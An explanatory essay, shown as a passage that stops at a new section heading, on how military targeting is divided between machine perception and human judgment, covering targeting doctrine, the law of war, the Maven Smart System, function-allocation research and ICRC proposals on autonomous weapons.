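# Dividing Military Targeting Between Machine Perception and Human Judgment

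## The targeting cycle and the judgments it contains

Targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to attack, match a weapon or other means to each target, and check the result. Commanders, intelligence analysts, planners and lawyers do this work together in a repeating series of steps called the targeting cycle. Over the past decade, armed forces have handed a growing share of it to software, especially visual tasks such as spotting vehicles in satellite images, following them in drone video and identifying them. Many proposals for military artificial intelligence (AI) would make this a standing division of labor, with machines detecting, tracking and identifying potential targets while people choose the kinds of target, weigh the harm to civilians and decide whether an attack is legitimate.

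Whether targeting can be divided between machine perception and human judgment depends on where in the cycle perception ends and judgment begins. US forces follow the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) is close to the American text and uses the American method for estimating civilian harm. Both divide the cycle into six phases.

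### Six phases

In a hypothetical war, one side fires ballistic missiles from trucks, and one of these launchers may be parked beside a village.

In the first phase, the joint force commander, the officer in charge of all land, sea and air units in the operation, sets objectives and issues targeting guidance. The guidance ranks kinds of target, gives criteria for identifying them and names the people who may approve targets on the commander's behalf. (In NATO, the North Atlantic Council, where the member governments sit, must also approve the broad sets of targets.) In this example, the commander ranks mobile launchers near the top. The commander has therefore decided that mobile launchers are worth attacking before anyone has seen the truck by the village.

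The second phase, target development, is mostly research. Analysts treat the enemy's missile force as a system of launchers, resupply vehicles, command links, fuel stores and roads, and look for the parts that matter most. Each candidate target gets an electronic folder. If a candidate looks easy to mischaracterize or may also serve civilians, the commander can ask intelligence agencies to vet it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make this vetting optional, and the agencies' doubts do not bind the commander. Validation is stricter. A board or similar body checks each candidate against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that limit when and how troops may use force) before it goes on a target list. A separate no-strike list holds hospitals, schools, religious sites and other protected places, including the village school if somebody has recorded the building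 as a school.

In the third phase, planners assess which available means could achieve the desired effect on each target and what else those means would do. Trained and certified staff produce a collateral damage estimate, a structured forecast of the civilian harm. The Joint Chiefs of Staff do not allow any "mechanistic or numeric process" to determine by itself whether a strike goes ahead. NATO likewise treats the estimate as an aid to the commander's judgment, not a replacement for it.

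In the fourth phase, the commander approves, amends or rejects the prioritized list of targets, and forces then receive their assignments. In the fifth, units plan their missions in detail and carry them out. In the sixth, assessment, staff estimate the damage, the performance of the weapon and the harm to civilians, and recommend whether to strike again. Their conclusions inform the next cycle, so a mistaken entry that staff miss during assessment can go through the process again.

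### When the target moves

A mobile launcher will probably move before a staff can complete the full cycle. For such targets, the doctrine provides a shorter sequence within the fifth phase: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this dynamic targeting, as opposed to deliberate targeting, which uses lists drawn up in advance.

*Find.* A drone camera detects a long vehicle next to a barn at the edge of the village. At this point the vehicle is only an "emerging target", something that merits a closer look. The staff may discard it, keep watching, pass it to the slower deliberate process or continue to the next step.

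*Fix.* Operators turn more sensors on the vehicle, establish its exact position, confirm what it is and estimate how long it will stay.

*Track.* They follow the truck. If it disappears under trees and a truck comes out on the far side, they have to repeat the fix, and perhaps the find, because it may be a different truck.

In the *target* step, operations staff validate the target against guidance, law and rules of engagement, resolve any restrictions, estimate collateral damage and put together options for engaging it. An officer with the necessary authority then approves one of the options or refuses them all.

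*Engage.* The crew receives the order and strikes. Until then, everyone involved has to keep watching for changes that would undo the decision, such as a bus stopping beside the truck.

In the *assess* step, someone takes a first look at the damage. NATO adds a step before this one, *exploit*, to take advantage of opportunities the strike creates.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff observe that finding, fixing, tracking and assessing rely heavily on surveillance, while the target and engage steps rely on labor and decision-making. Most proposals to divide the work would follow this distinction. It is a sensible place to start, but the fix step complicates it because that step produces "positive identification". In the American text, this means an identification derived from observing and analyzing the target's characteristics. NATO goes further and says that positive identification provides "reasonable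 certainty" that the thing observed "is a valid military objective". Under that wording, whoever completes the fix has already answered part of the legal question, two steps before the lawyers and the approving officer consider it.

Time pressure has a similar effect. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that a dynamic target may go to execution with a less detailed description than a deliberate one. They also note that when a single aircraft carries both sensors and weapons, finding and fixing can happen almost at once, followed by a much shorter approval process.

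### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The approving officer has to apply three main legal rules. The treaty that states them most fully is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has signed the protocol but not ratified it.

Distinction is the basic principle. Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict always to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 protects civilians from attack unless, and for such time as, they take a direct part in hostilities. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralization offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances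 at the time. A missile launcher meets the first condition by its nature. A barn is a civilian object, but it can become a military objective if somebody hides a launcher in it, and can lose that status when the launcher leaves.

Article 50 requires an attacker in doubt about whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. Article 52 contains a similar presumption for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. NATO adopts the presumption for objects, but the United States attached a formal reservation to that passage in 2021. It argued that customary law contains no such presumption for persons or objects, and that such a presumption might require more certainty than combat allows. In 2023 the Pentagon revised its Law of War Manual and came much closer to the treaty rule, telling commanders to presume that persons and objects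 are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

The presumption applies only while there is doubt. It protects the barn as long as the entry reads "unknown vehicle, possibly inside". Once the entry is changed to "launcher inside", there is no longer any doubt and the presumption stops applying, whether or not there is a launcher.

The proportionality rule in articles 51 and 57 prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause incidental civilian death, injury or damage excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The treaty does not specify how to weigh the harm against the advantage. In the imagined case, the commander must weigh the likely harm to the villagers against the value of removing one launcher, and reasonable commanders could disagree. If they knew the vehicle was a water tanker, they would agree,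 because attacking it would bring no military advantage.

Under the precautions in article 57, those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is neither civilian nor specially protected, choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimize civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. NATO interprets "feasible" as what is practically possible with the information reasonably available, and expects attackers to rely on both the facts they have and those they should reasonably have obtained. The article 57 duties are duties of conduct, so a commander who is wrong about a target has not necessarily breached them. Compliance depends partly on the commander's effort to find out, and it is far from clear how much a software label counts toward that effort.

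### What a machine can report, and how it can be wrong

Software can detect, track, and identify the truck. Detection means determining that something is there. Tracking means following it over time and keeping it separate from other moving objects. Identification means classifying it at increasing levels of detail, as a vehicle, a large truck, a missile launcher, or an enemy missile launcher. A system can be good at recognizing vehicles but poor at determining whether one is an enemy missile launcher.

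The system can make two kinds of error. A false positive is something it wrongly identifies as a target, such as a water tanker labeled as a launcher. A missed target is a real target, such as a launcher, that it fails to report. Raising the threshold, the score above which the system reports a target, reduces false positives but increases missed targets, so somebody has to choose where to set it.

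The value of a single report also depends on the base rate, the share of true targets among everything the system looks at. In an invented example, software scans 10,000 vehicles, 10 of which are launchers. It recognizes 9 of the launchers and wrongly flags one in every hundred of the other vehicles, so the staff receives about 109 alerts, of which only 9 are launchers. The software classifies 99 percent of vehicles correctly, but about eleven out of twelve alerts are wrong. An officer who hears only the first figure will trust the alerts far too much.

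### Advising a person and acting without one

The next step after the machine produces an output depends on which of two kinds of system it belongs to. One kind, the decision-support system, processes data to inform or recommend a decision that a person then makes. *Frequently asked questions*, a short guide from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), lists the particular risks of these systems as unreliable and unpredictable outputs and people's over-reliance on them.

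An autonomous weapon system, once a person has activated it, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* explains that sensors measure heat, shape, speed or radar emissions, and the weapon strikes when the measurements match a target profile, a general description of a type of object. This does not require AI. Landmines fit the definition, as do some of the close-in guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship. A missile that steers itself toward a target chosen by a person is not an autonomous weapon. Apart from mines, armed forces have mostly used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and under the supervision of an operator who can intervene. The ICRC sees these limits loosening and wants states, which have discussed the subject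 for over a decade, to agree on a binding treaty.

Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons place human judgment at different moments. With decision support, the software identifies a launcher, and an officer then considers that particular launcher, barn and village. With an autonomous weapon, the officer makes the judgment before the machine identifies a target, and nobody reviews the identification before the strike. The ICRC holds that the person who activates such a weapon must assess in advance whether every strike it might make would be lawful, over the whole area and for the whole time it is active, without knowing which truck will trigger it.

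In its short guide, the ICRC asks that military AI in general, including decision-support systems, support human decision-making and not replace it. For autonomous weapons, it says more specifically that machines can carry out "certain technical tasks", but people must determine whether an object is a military objective. This is the legal form of the proposed division of labor, and it assumes that people can hand over the technical task without handing over part of that determination.

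### The Maven Smart System

The largest working example is the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that grew out of Project Maven. The Pentagon began the project in 2017 to label objects in drone footage, because cameras were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main contractor.

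The most detailed public account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, which draws in part on unpublished Palantir documents. Maven gathers drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and written reports onto one map. In 2024 the US command for the Middle East was feeding it data from 179 sources. Computer-vision models mark possible targets with a yellow box, and analysts review and validate the labels. A user can then select a detection, compare the aircraft or other means that could reach it by time, distance and fuel, look at a ranked list of suggestions, order the strike and watch the result. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in March 2026 that the same work used to take eight or nine separate systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Language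 models (Anthropic's Claude in early 2026) let users ask about the data in plain English and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

Maven has long done more than perception, and now covers the find, fix and track steps of the targeting cycle, much of the target step, and the paperwork around the remaining steps.

Use of the Maven Smart System has spread quickly. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every US combatant command was using it by March 2026. By then the Pentagon had also decided to give it a permanent budget line. The number of users grew from about 20,000 in May 2025 to more than 100,000 by September 2026, according to a Pentagon official quoted in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). Poland has also bought the system, according to Adamowski's *Poland picks Palantir's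 Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (2026).

In the first 24 hours of the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS estimates is ten times what was possible before the system existed. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The head of the Pentagon's mapping and imagery agency has said that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, according to a third-hand account in Tom's Hardware. If a cell of 20 people had to review recommendations at that rate, each person would have 72 seconds for each one. A staff need not use Maven at full capacity, but the rate indicates how cursory human review could become without anyone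 formally abolishing it.

All of these numbers measure speed, staff or volume, and the public record on accuracy is poor. In early tests made public in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for the 18th Airborne's human analysts, and it did worse away from the desert terrain that dominated its training data. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, so those figures are a weak guide to the system of late 2026, but CSIS offers no newer ones. It asserts that the system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but the evidence it presents is about tempo and headcount. A count of targets struck also doesn't show how many matched their description on the target list. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that a Tomahawk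 missile hit an elementary school in Minab on the same first day of the war.

Palantir responds to such worries by saying that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* (2026). This may well be accurate about who orders the strike. But before an officer rules on the truck beside the village, software may have found the vehicle, classified it and ranked the means of destroying it. The officer then applies distinction, proportionality and precautions to the only picture available, which the software produced. The decision about whether the truck may be attacked may therefore not rest wholly with a person, since it depends on the software's judgment of what the vehicle is.

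## Drawing the line between machine tasks and human tasks

Software that finds and classifies a truck shapes an officer's targeting decision before the officer makes it, so anyone who wants to keep that decision human has to specify which tasks the software may take over. Engineers call dividing a system's tasks between people and machines "function allocation." They have practiced it since the early days of air traffic control, and most proposals for targeting borrow their method.

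### The main proposals

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, argues in *Centaur Warfighting* (2016) that people and automation can share work rather than compete for it. The title refers to a form of chess in which a person and a computer play as a team. Scharre wants machines to provide speed and precision, and people to provide judgment and flexibility when something unforeseen happens. He describes three roles a person can have in a weapon system. The essential operator performs a task the weapon needs in order to work, such as guiding it to the target. The moral agent judges whether the use of force is right. The fail-safe notices when the system is malfunctioning or circumstances have changed, and stops it. Better technology can make the operator unnecessary, but Scharre sees value in keeping a person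 in the other two roles.

In the truck example, software would find and follow the truck, and the officer would decide whether destroying a launcher justifies the danger to the village. The officer would also have to stop the strike if the truck turned out to be a water tanker. For that, the officer would need a way to see the truck that doesn't depend on the software that mislabeled it, so the fail-safe role requires the human to do some of the perception.

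*Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) divides tasks between people and machines by the kind of thinking each task takes. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy fighter pilot, uses three kinds of behavior distinguished by the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen and adds a fourth, expertise. Skill-based behavior is practiced and nearly automatic, like keeping an aircraft level or a camera on a moving truck. Rule-based behavior follows a procedure, such as checking the truck's position against the no-strike list. Knowledge-based behavior is reasoning from an understanding of how things work when no procedure quite fits, such as working out why a launcher would stand in the open beside a barn at noon. Expertise comes from using such knowledge in many different and uncertain situations, including equipment failures. Cummings considers skill-based tasks the best candidates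 for automation and argues that people should lead, with machines assisting, in tasks that need expertise.

Where identification falls in this scheme depends on the conditions. Identifying a common vehicle in a clear image is close to a skill, but identifying a truck covered by a tarpaulin on a smoky road takes knowledge. Cummings says even the simplest automation needs reliable sensors, and judged in 2014 that computer vision lagged far behind human sight. Computer vision has improved greatly since then, so more of the work now falls to machines under the same scheme.

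In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons: Meaningful Human Control or Meaningful Human Certification?* (2019), Cummings proposes that people choose the targets and that a weapon may then find and strike them on its own if testing has certified that it does so at least as well as people. Pilots and gunners under stress also misidentify targets, sometimes hitting their own side, and Cummings doubts that having a person release the weapon is enough to make a strike safer.

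Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who has campaigned for a ban on autonomous weapons, worries more about the state of mind of the person who approves. Sharkey's *Guidelines for the Human Control of Weapons Systems* (2018) sets out five levels of supervisory control:

1. A person deliberates about a target and then starts the attack.
2. Software offers several targets and a person chooses which to attack.
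3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. Software selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. Software selects a target and attacks without involving a person.

Sharkey accepts level 1, and would accept level 2 if the person actually deliberates, with enough time and knowledge of what is happening around the target. Sharkey rejects level 3 because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer and stop looking for reasons against it. A short veto period makes the bias worse. By this standard, the same software can be acceptable or unacceptable depending on how people use it. A Maven user is at level 2 when comparing several marked vehicles and picking one, but at level 3 when confirming yellow boxes one at a time, with 72 seconds for each.

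The official American standard is looser. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, replaced a 2012 version. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The directive bans no type of weapon, though some types need an extra review. According to Lawfare, some Pentagon leaders had taken that review to be a barrier to developing autonomous systems at all before the 2023 revision. Human Rights Watch (2023) found the new version inadequate on ethical, legal and accountability grounds.

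Nobody has formally defined an "appropriate" level of human judgment. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, recalls that in 2016 the US mission to the United Nations called the standard deliberately vague, because the right level depends on the environment in which the weapon operates. Tan imagines a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a formation of enemy tanks that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. A person chose the formation as the target, but it is unclear whether that choice allows the drones to search for each tank separately.

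The directive's wording may have changed since. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on June 5, President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary with concerns about a rapid update and asked what would offset the risks if the update reduced human judgment over the use of force. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline.

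Congress may also write the human-judgment standard into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft in June that would do this and specify what the standard requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system and to intervene or shut it down, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind how it selects targets. A weapon could meet all of these requirements even if a machine had identified every target. The directive also concerns weapon systems, whereas much of the AI in the war with Iran worked on steps before and after a weapon is fired. Tan expects this to put pressure on any policy that centers on the weapon.

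### The method behind the proposals

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and colleagues wrote a report for the US National Research Council on how to design an air traffic control system. The report listed people as better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognizing patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts, generalizing from particular cases and exercising judgment. It listed machines as better at working fast, applying force, repeating tasks, calculating and doing several things at once. Engineers still call such comparisons Fitts lists, or MABA-MABA, short for "men are better at, machines are better at."

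The 1951 list puts both perception and judgment on the human side. Today's military proposals move much of perception to the machine side and leave judgment with humans. That is a reasonable response to better machines, but it means the line depends on the technology of the time, which gives no reason to expect it to stay where it is.

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined the method in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). They divided a task into four stages of information processing and let the designer choose a level of automation for each stage. Their scale runs from level 1, where the computer offers no help, to level 10, where it decides everything and ignores the person. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited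 time to veto. Sharkey's levels adapt this kind of scale to weapons.

The table places the main tasks from the launcher example in the four stages.

| Stage | Targeting task | Little automation | Much automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Detecting and tracking the truck | An operator steers the camera and watches the video | Software steers the sensors and reports detections |
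| Information analysis | Identifying the truck, estimating civilian harm | Software measures the truck and an analyst identifies it | Software reports one label, "launcher" |
| Decision and action selection | Deciding whether to attack, and by what means | Staff draw up the options and an officer chooses | Software chooses an option unless an officer vetoes it |
| Action implementation | Releasing and guiding the weapon | A crew releases and steers it | The weapon launches and steers itself |

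The usual proposal is to automate much of the work in the first two rows and little in the third. Parasuraman and colleagues accepted high levels of automation for acquiring and analyzing information, as long as the automation was reliable. They advised against high levels for decisions in which a mistake would have serious consequences, because people who receive only conclusions lose track of the situation and may fail to step in when the automation is wrong. Their argument for this division does not depend on whether people or machines are better at the work.

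The second row causes the most difficulty because the model counts identification as analysis, but under NATO's definition identification already settles part of the legal question. A designer who automates the second row and reserves the third for humans has therefore automated part of the decision.

### Objections to dividing the work by ability

Nehemiah Jordan attacked the Fitts list in *Allocation of Functions Between Man and Machines in Automated Systems* (1963). To compare a person with a machine, an engineer has to describe the person's work in terms that fit a machine. Jordan argued that an engineer who can do that can generally build a machine that does the work better, so the comparison tends to end with the machine replacing the person. He considered people and machines complementary, and therefore not comparable. Machines are consistent but inflexible and people are the opposite,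 so a good design uses each to make up for the other's weaknesses.

Sidney Dekker and David Woods, in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), objected to the assumption that a machine can replace a person in one task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. The person acquires new tasks, such as monitoring the machine, working out why it did something and recovering when it fails. An analyst who no longer watches drone video now supervises a program that analyzes it, which requires different skills. Dekker and Woods argued that designers should spend less time on who controls what and more on how people and machines work together.

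In *Joint Cognitive Systems* (2005), Erik Hollnagel and David Woods analyze people and machines as one unit and ask whether that unit can stay in control as the situation changes. An accurate classifier and a competent officer may still perform poorly together if neither can detect the other's errors.

Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, tested something close to this with 12 professional pilots, whose experience ranged from under 100 to 5,500 flying hours. In a simulator, each pilot had to follow a flight path and watch five lights and four gauges for faults. The pilot also had to find targets on the ground, identify each as a cube, sphere or pyramid, and release the matching weapon.

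Hancock automated only the targeting. In manual runs the pilots did everything. With partial automation the computer found and identified the target but the pilot released the weapon, and with full automation the computer also released the weapon. Each automated run lasted six minutes and included six targets, and on the last target the computer chose the wrong weapon. Before the fully automated run, Hancock told the pilots that they would have to report how many targets the computer had destroyed correctly, so that they would not ignore it.

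Pilots followed the flight path most accurately with full automation, less accurately with partial automation and least accurately under manual control. (The averages Hancock prints for manual and automated flight contradict this and appear to have been swapped.) Pilots reacted to faults faster with partial automation (3.28 seconds on average) than with full automation (3.81 seconds), but neither differed significantly from manual control. Hancock had expected full automation to feel more demanding because pilots would be responsible for shots they did not control, but their workload ratings did not differ.

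Hancock concluded that pilots should keep control of weapon release, but a half-second advantage in watching gauges is weak support for that, especially since full automation produced better flying. The experiment also could not compare targeting performance directly, because pilots did no targeting under full automation and otherwise scored close to the maximum, with only a few simple shapes to identify. The stronger finding is that pilots flew and watched their gauges differently under the two forms of automation, even though Hancock had left those tasks unchanged and varied only who released the weapon. Hancock's explanation is that pilots kept their eyes on the middle of the display to check on the computer when it could fire by itself, and were freer to look elsewhere when it needed their consent. Dekker and Woods describe this kind of side effect.

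### Confirming what the truck is

Suppose that a staff wants software to confirm whether the truck beside the barn is a launcher.

A designer using a Fitts list asks whether software or an analyst is better at recognizing launchers, and how the answer depends on weather, altitude and sensor. If the software is better, the designer chooses a level of automation. The software might show every plausible label, show only the best one, or record "launcher" unless somebody objects. The designer then specifies how accurate the software must be and who signs off on the result.

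A designer who thinks in terms of a joint cognitive system starts with what the analyst did before the software was introduced. In this invented case, an analyst used to watch a vehicle for 20 minutes before naming it, and would have seen this truck stop at three houses while people came out with buckets. The official task was identification, but the analyst was also learning about the village and collecting reasons for doubt to pass on to the officer. The software labels the vehicle in four seconds. Even if it recognizes launchers from a single image better than the analyst does, nobody has seen the buckets. The designer has to ask who will notice such things, what would make the officer doubt a label, whether an analyst who disagrees can correct the record, and whether analysts will still be able to recognize a launcher after two years of approving labels. The designer must also decide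 what the software shows the officer, who no longer has a colleague who watched the truck.

The second set of questions is harder to answer, which is one reason lists have survived so much criticism. Cummings acknowledges the objections of Dekker and Woods but points out that engineers with little training in human behavior want clear criteria, and that levels of automation at least gave them a language for discussing designs. Lists also make testing easier. A buyer can require software to identify launchers in a given set of images at a given rate, and refuse delivery if it fails. Good coordination is much harder to write into a contract. And after a bad strike, investigators need to know whose task it was to identify the truck.

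These are real advantages, but testing the software and the officer separately misses errors that arise between them, as when the tanker in the invented case was mistaken for a launcher. Armed forces could test the two together by giving a staff the software in an exercise, planting some false labels and counting how many reach approval. Hancock did this on a small scale by making the computer choose the wrong weapon. A clear list can also make an officer responsible for a decision without giving the officer any means of checking the facts behind it. Hancock calls a similar predicament "responsibility without authority".

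It is probably sensible to draw up the list and then use exercises to see how it changes the work. Researchers already mix the two approaches. *Function Allocation in Human-Machine Teaming* (Begum and Aqlan, 2025) identified 149 papers on the subject and examined 17 closely. It found researchers recommending both that people and machines compensate for each other's weaknesses, much as Fitts proposed, and that they act as team players.

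### If machines come to perceive better

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, would let machines go further. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he argues that robots might eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do in the same circumstances, though not perfectly. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire until the target is certain. It has no fear, anger or desire for revenge. It can combine information from more sensors than a person can, and need not ignore evidence that contradicts expectations, as people under stress often do. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor," software that would block any attack that broke rules derived from the law of war.

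If machines should handle perception because they are better at it, they should also take over the later judgments once they are better at those. Jordan expected comparisons between humans and machines to lead to this conclusion. To keep the judgments human permanently, defenders of the division need a reason that would still hold as machines improve.

Some arguments for where to draw the line rely on the law, which the ICRC reads as leaving it to people to determine what is a military objective. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual agrees that the rules bind people and not weapons, but reads them as allowing a person to comply by deciding carefully when and where to use an autonomous weapon. Both readings require human judgment, though the American one allows it to come much earlier. The legal argument holds as long as the law stays the same, but states cannot use it to decide whether to change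 the law once machines perform better.

Others appeal to responsibility. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that if a weapon is autonomous enough, nobody can fairly be blamed for what it does, and punishing the machine would be meaningless. A supporter of Arkin can reply that the commander who sent the weapon is responsible, as with any other weapon, though this reply is strongest when the commander could foresee what the weapon would do. Requiring a human decision does not by itself solve the problem. If an officer approves the label "launcher" with no other information and the label is wrong, the officer can be punished afterwards but had little chance to prevent the mistake.

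Another answer is that these judgments depend on context. The value of destroying one launcher depends on how many the enemy has left and what the commander plans to do next week, and an image of the launcher shows neither. But a machine could also be given the campaign plan, and newer models can already reason about a whole scene. If the argument is only that machines lack context, it will weaken as they get more of it.

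A better version of the argument is that investigators can check identification against physical evidence but cannot check proportionality that way. After a strike, they can examine the wreck to find out whether the truck was a launcher, but the wreck cannot show whether the deaths of three villagers were excessive in relation to it. Cummings's certification would therefore work for identification, but for proportionality it could only measure agreement with human judges, whose judgment would still set the standard, even if cameras improved. However, this argument reserves only the weighing of harm against advantage for humans. A government could accept it and still let a machine identify and strike targets by itself, as long as a commander had done the weighing in advance.

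## Choosing which targets a machine may engage on its own

A commander who weighs a strike in advance must judge a target that nobody has seen yet. This is easier for some kinds of target than for others, and the ICRC has based a treaty proposal on that difference. Under the proposal, autonomous weapons could engage only military objectives by nature, meaning inherently military objects such as tanks, warships and military radars. The treaty would also ban autonomous weapons that target people and set further limits, including on area and duration.

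### Four routes to becoming a military objective

Article 52 requires a military objective both to contribute effectively to military action and to offer the attacker a definite military advantage. The contribution can come from the object's nature, location, purpose or use. "Use" means the object's current function, and "purpose" means what the enemy intends to do with it. The hill, the bridge and the hotel in the table are examples from the ICRC.

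| Route | Example | Why it contributes | How the contribution can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature | A tank | It exists to fight | The tank becomes a wreck |
| Location | A hill | It gives the enemy a view of the road | The front moves |
| Purpose | A bridge | Enemy forces are about to cross it | The enemy changes its plan |
| Use | A hotel | Troops are staying there | The troops leave |

Under the proposed limit, an officer could send an autonomous weapon to look for missile launchers, which are military by nature, but not for barns that might hide them, because a barn becomes a military objective only through its use.

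### Why the target's status has to stay the same

The ICRC starts from the officer's duty to judge every possible strike before activating the weapon, with nothing more specific to go on than a target profile. But the target must legally be a military objective when the weapon hits it, which may be much later. The officer can judge this in advance only if the things that match the profile are likely to keep the same legal status until the strike. Armed forces should therefore use autonomous weapons only against targets whose status is stable.

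Tanks, fighter jets, warships and military radars largely meet this condition, because their contribution to the enemy's military action varies little with context. A civilian truck that the enemy has requisitioned to take soldiers to the front does not meet it, because the truck is a military objective only while the enemy uses it that way. An officer might activate the weapon at dawn, when the truck is full of soldiers, and the weapon might detect it at noon, when its owner has it back.

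The ICRC also argues that objects that are military by nature are easier to recognize. A weapon that responds to the sonar signature, shape and direction of travel of a type of enemy submarine is unlikely to strike a merchant ship. A weapon meant for utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over could easily strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

Targets with a stable military status are often easy to recognize, but some targets have only one of these properties. A hotel housing troops at known coordinates is easy to recognize, but its status changes when the troops leave. A missile launcher is military wherever it goes, but under a tarpaulin it may look like a water tanker. Limiting autonomous weapons to targets with a stable status would stop an officer from sending one against the hotel, but the weapon could still mistake a tanker for a launcher.

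### Why the proposal rules out people

A person's legal status can change faster than a truck's. The law protects soldiers from the moment they surrender, or once wounds or unconsciousness leave them defenseless. States have not agreed on a single way to surrender. According to the ICRC, Belgium and France regard a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. A soldier laying down a rifle to raise both hands may look much the same to a sensor as one about to shoulder it and fire. A wounded soldier may lie still, gesture incoherently or move toward the enemy line to get medical help.

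Whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities, and so loses protection, can depend on motive. Suppose a civilian steals weapons from a military base. A camera would record the same theft whatever the motive. The law still protects the thief if the motive is personal gain, but soldiers may attack the thief during the theft if the aim is to help the other side.

The law also forbids denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC warns that an army could break this rule by releasing swarms of anti-personnel weapons that cannot recognize surrender or injury. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC also supports the ban because police forces, criminals and terrorists may get such weapons once they exist.

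Part of this argument may stop being true as technology improves. A future weapon might recognize raised hands better than a frightened soldier does, as Arkin would expect. The point about timing holds however well the weapon recognizes gestures, because the officer who activated it made no judgment about the particular soldier it struck. This will not persuade someone who thinks an officer may rely on a well-tested machine to make that judgment. That disagreement is legal rather than technical, because the ICRC interprets the law as ruling out such reliance.

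### Tanks are not always lawful targets

A weapon that looks for tanks will detect the same hull and much the same engine heat whether the crew is fighting, unconscious or about to surrender. It would also strike an armored vehicle in which the enemy was moving prisoners. The ban on targeting people would not protect the people inside, because the target profile describes a vehicle. The ICRC wants a human supervisor who can intervene, but that helps the crew only if the supervisor can see them in time to stop the attack.

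Other objects resemble lawful targets. The ICRC counts armored personnel carriers as typical military vehicles, but armies use some of them as ambulances, which the law protects. Some towns display old tanks as war memorials. Armies also build decoys. Striking a decoy wastes the weapon, and if the decoy is beside a house, the strike may also kill the people inside for no military gain. An enemy that works out the target profile can place decoys to control where these strikes land.

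Even a real enemy tank may fail the condition of military advantage. Destroying an abandoned tank that is out of fuel and far behind the attacker's own lines may achieve nothing. The same may be true of tanks returning home under a ceasefire agreed after the officer activated the weapon. The ICRC seems to recognize the problem, since it accepts classification in advance only "to some extent" even for objects that are military by nature. Its claim about stability mainly concerns what such objects contribute to the enemy, while the advantage of destroying them still depends on how the war is going.

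Limiting targets to objects that are military by nature does not ensure that a strike is proportionate either. The launcher beside the village is such an object, and a weapon under no other restriction could strike it while children were walking past. This is why the ICRC would also confine autonomous weapons to places without civilians.

A larger difficulty is that the limit leaves out so much targeting. Armed forces now spend much of their effort on trucks, buildings and people. They could go on attacking all of these with weapons that a person directs, and finding them with decision-support software, which the ICRC expressly leaves out of its analysis. The limit would not apply to an officer who confirmed the label "truck carrying fighters" after a minute's glance. A force might even respond to a strict limit on autonomous weapons by adding a hasty approval step, so that its weapons no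 longer counted as autonomous.

### The case that existing law is enough

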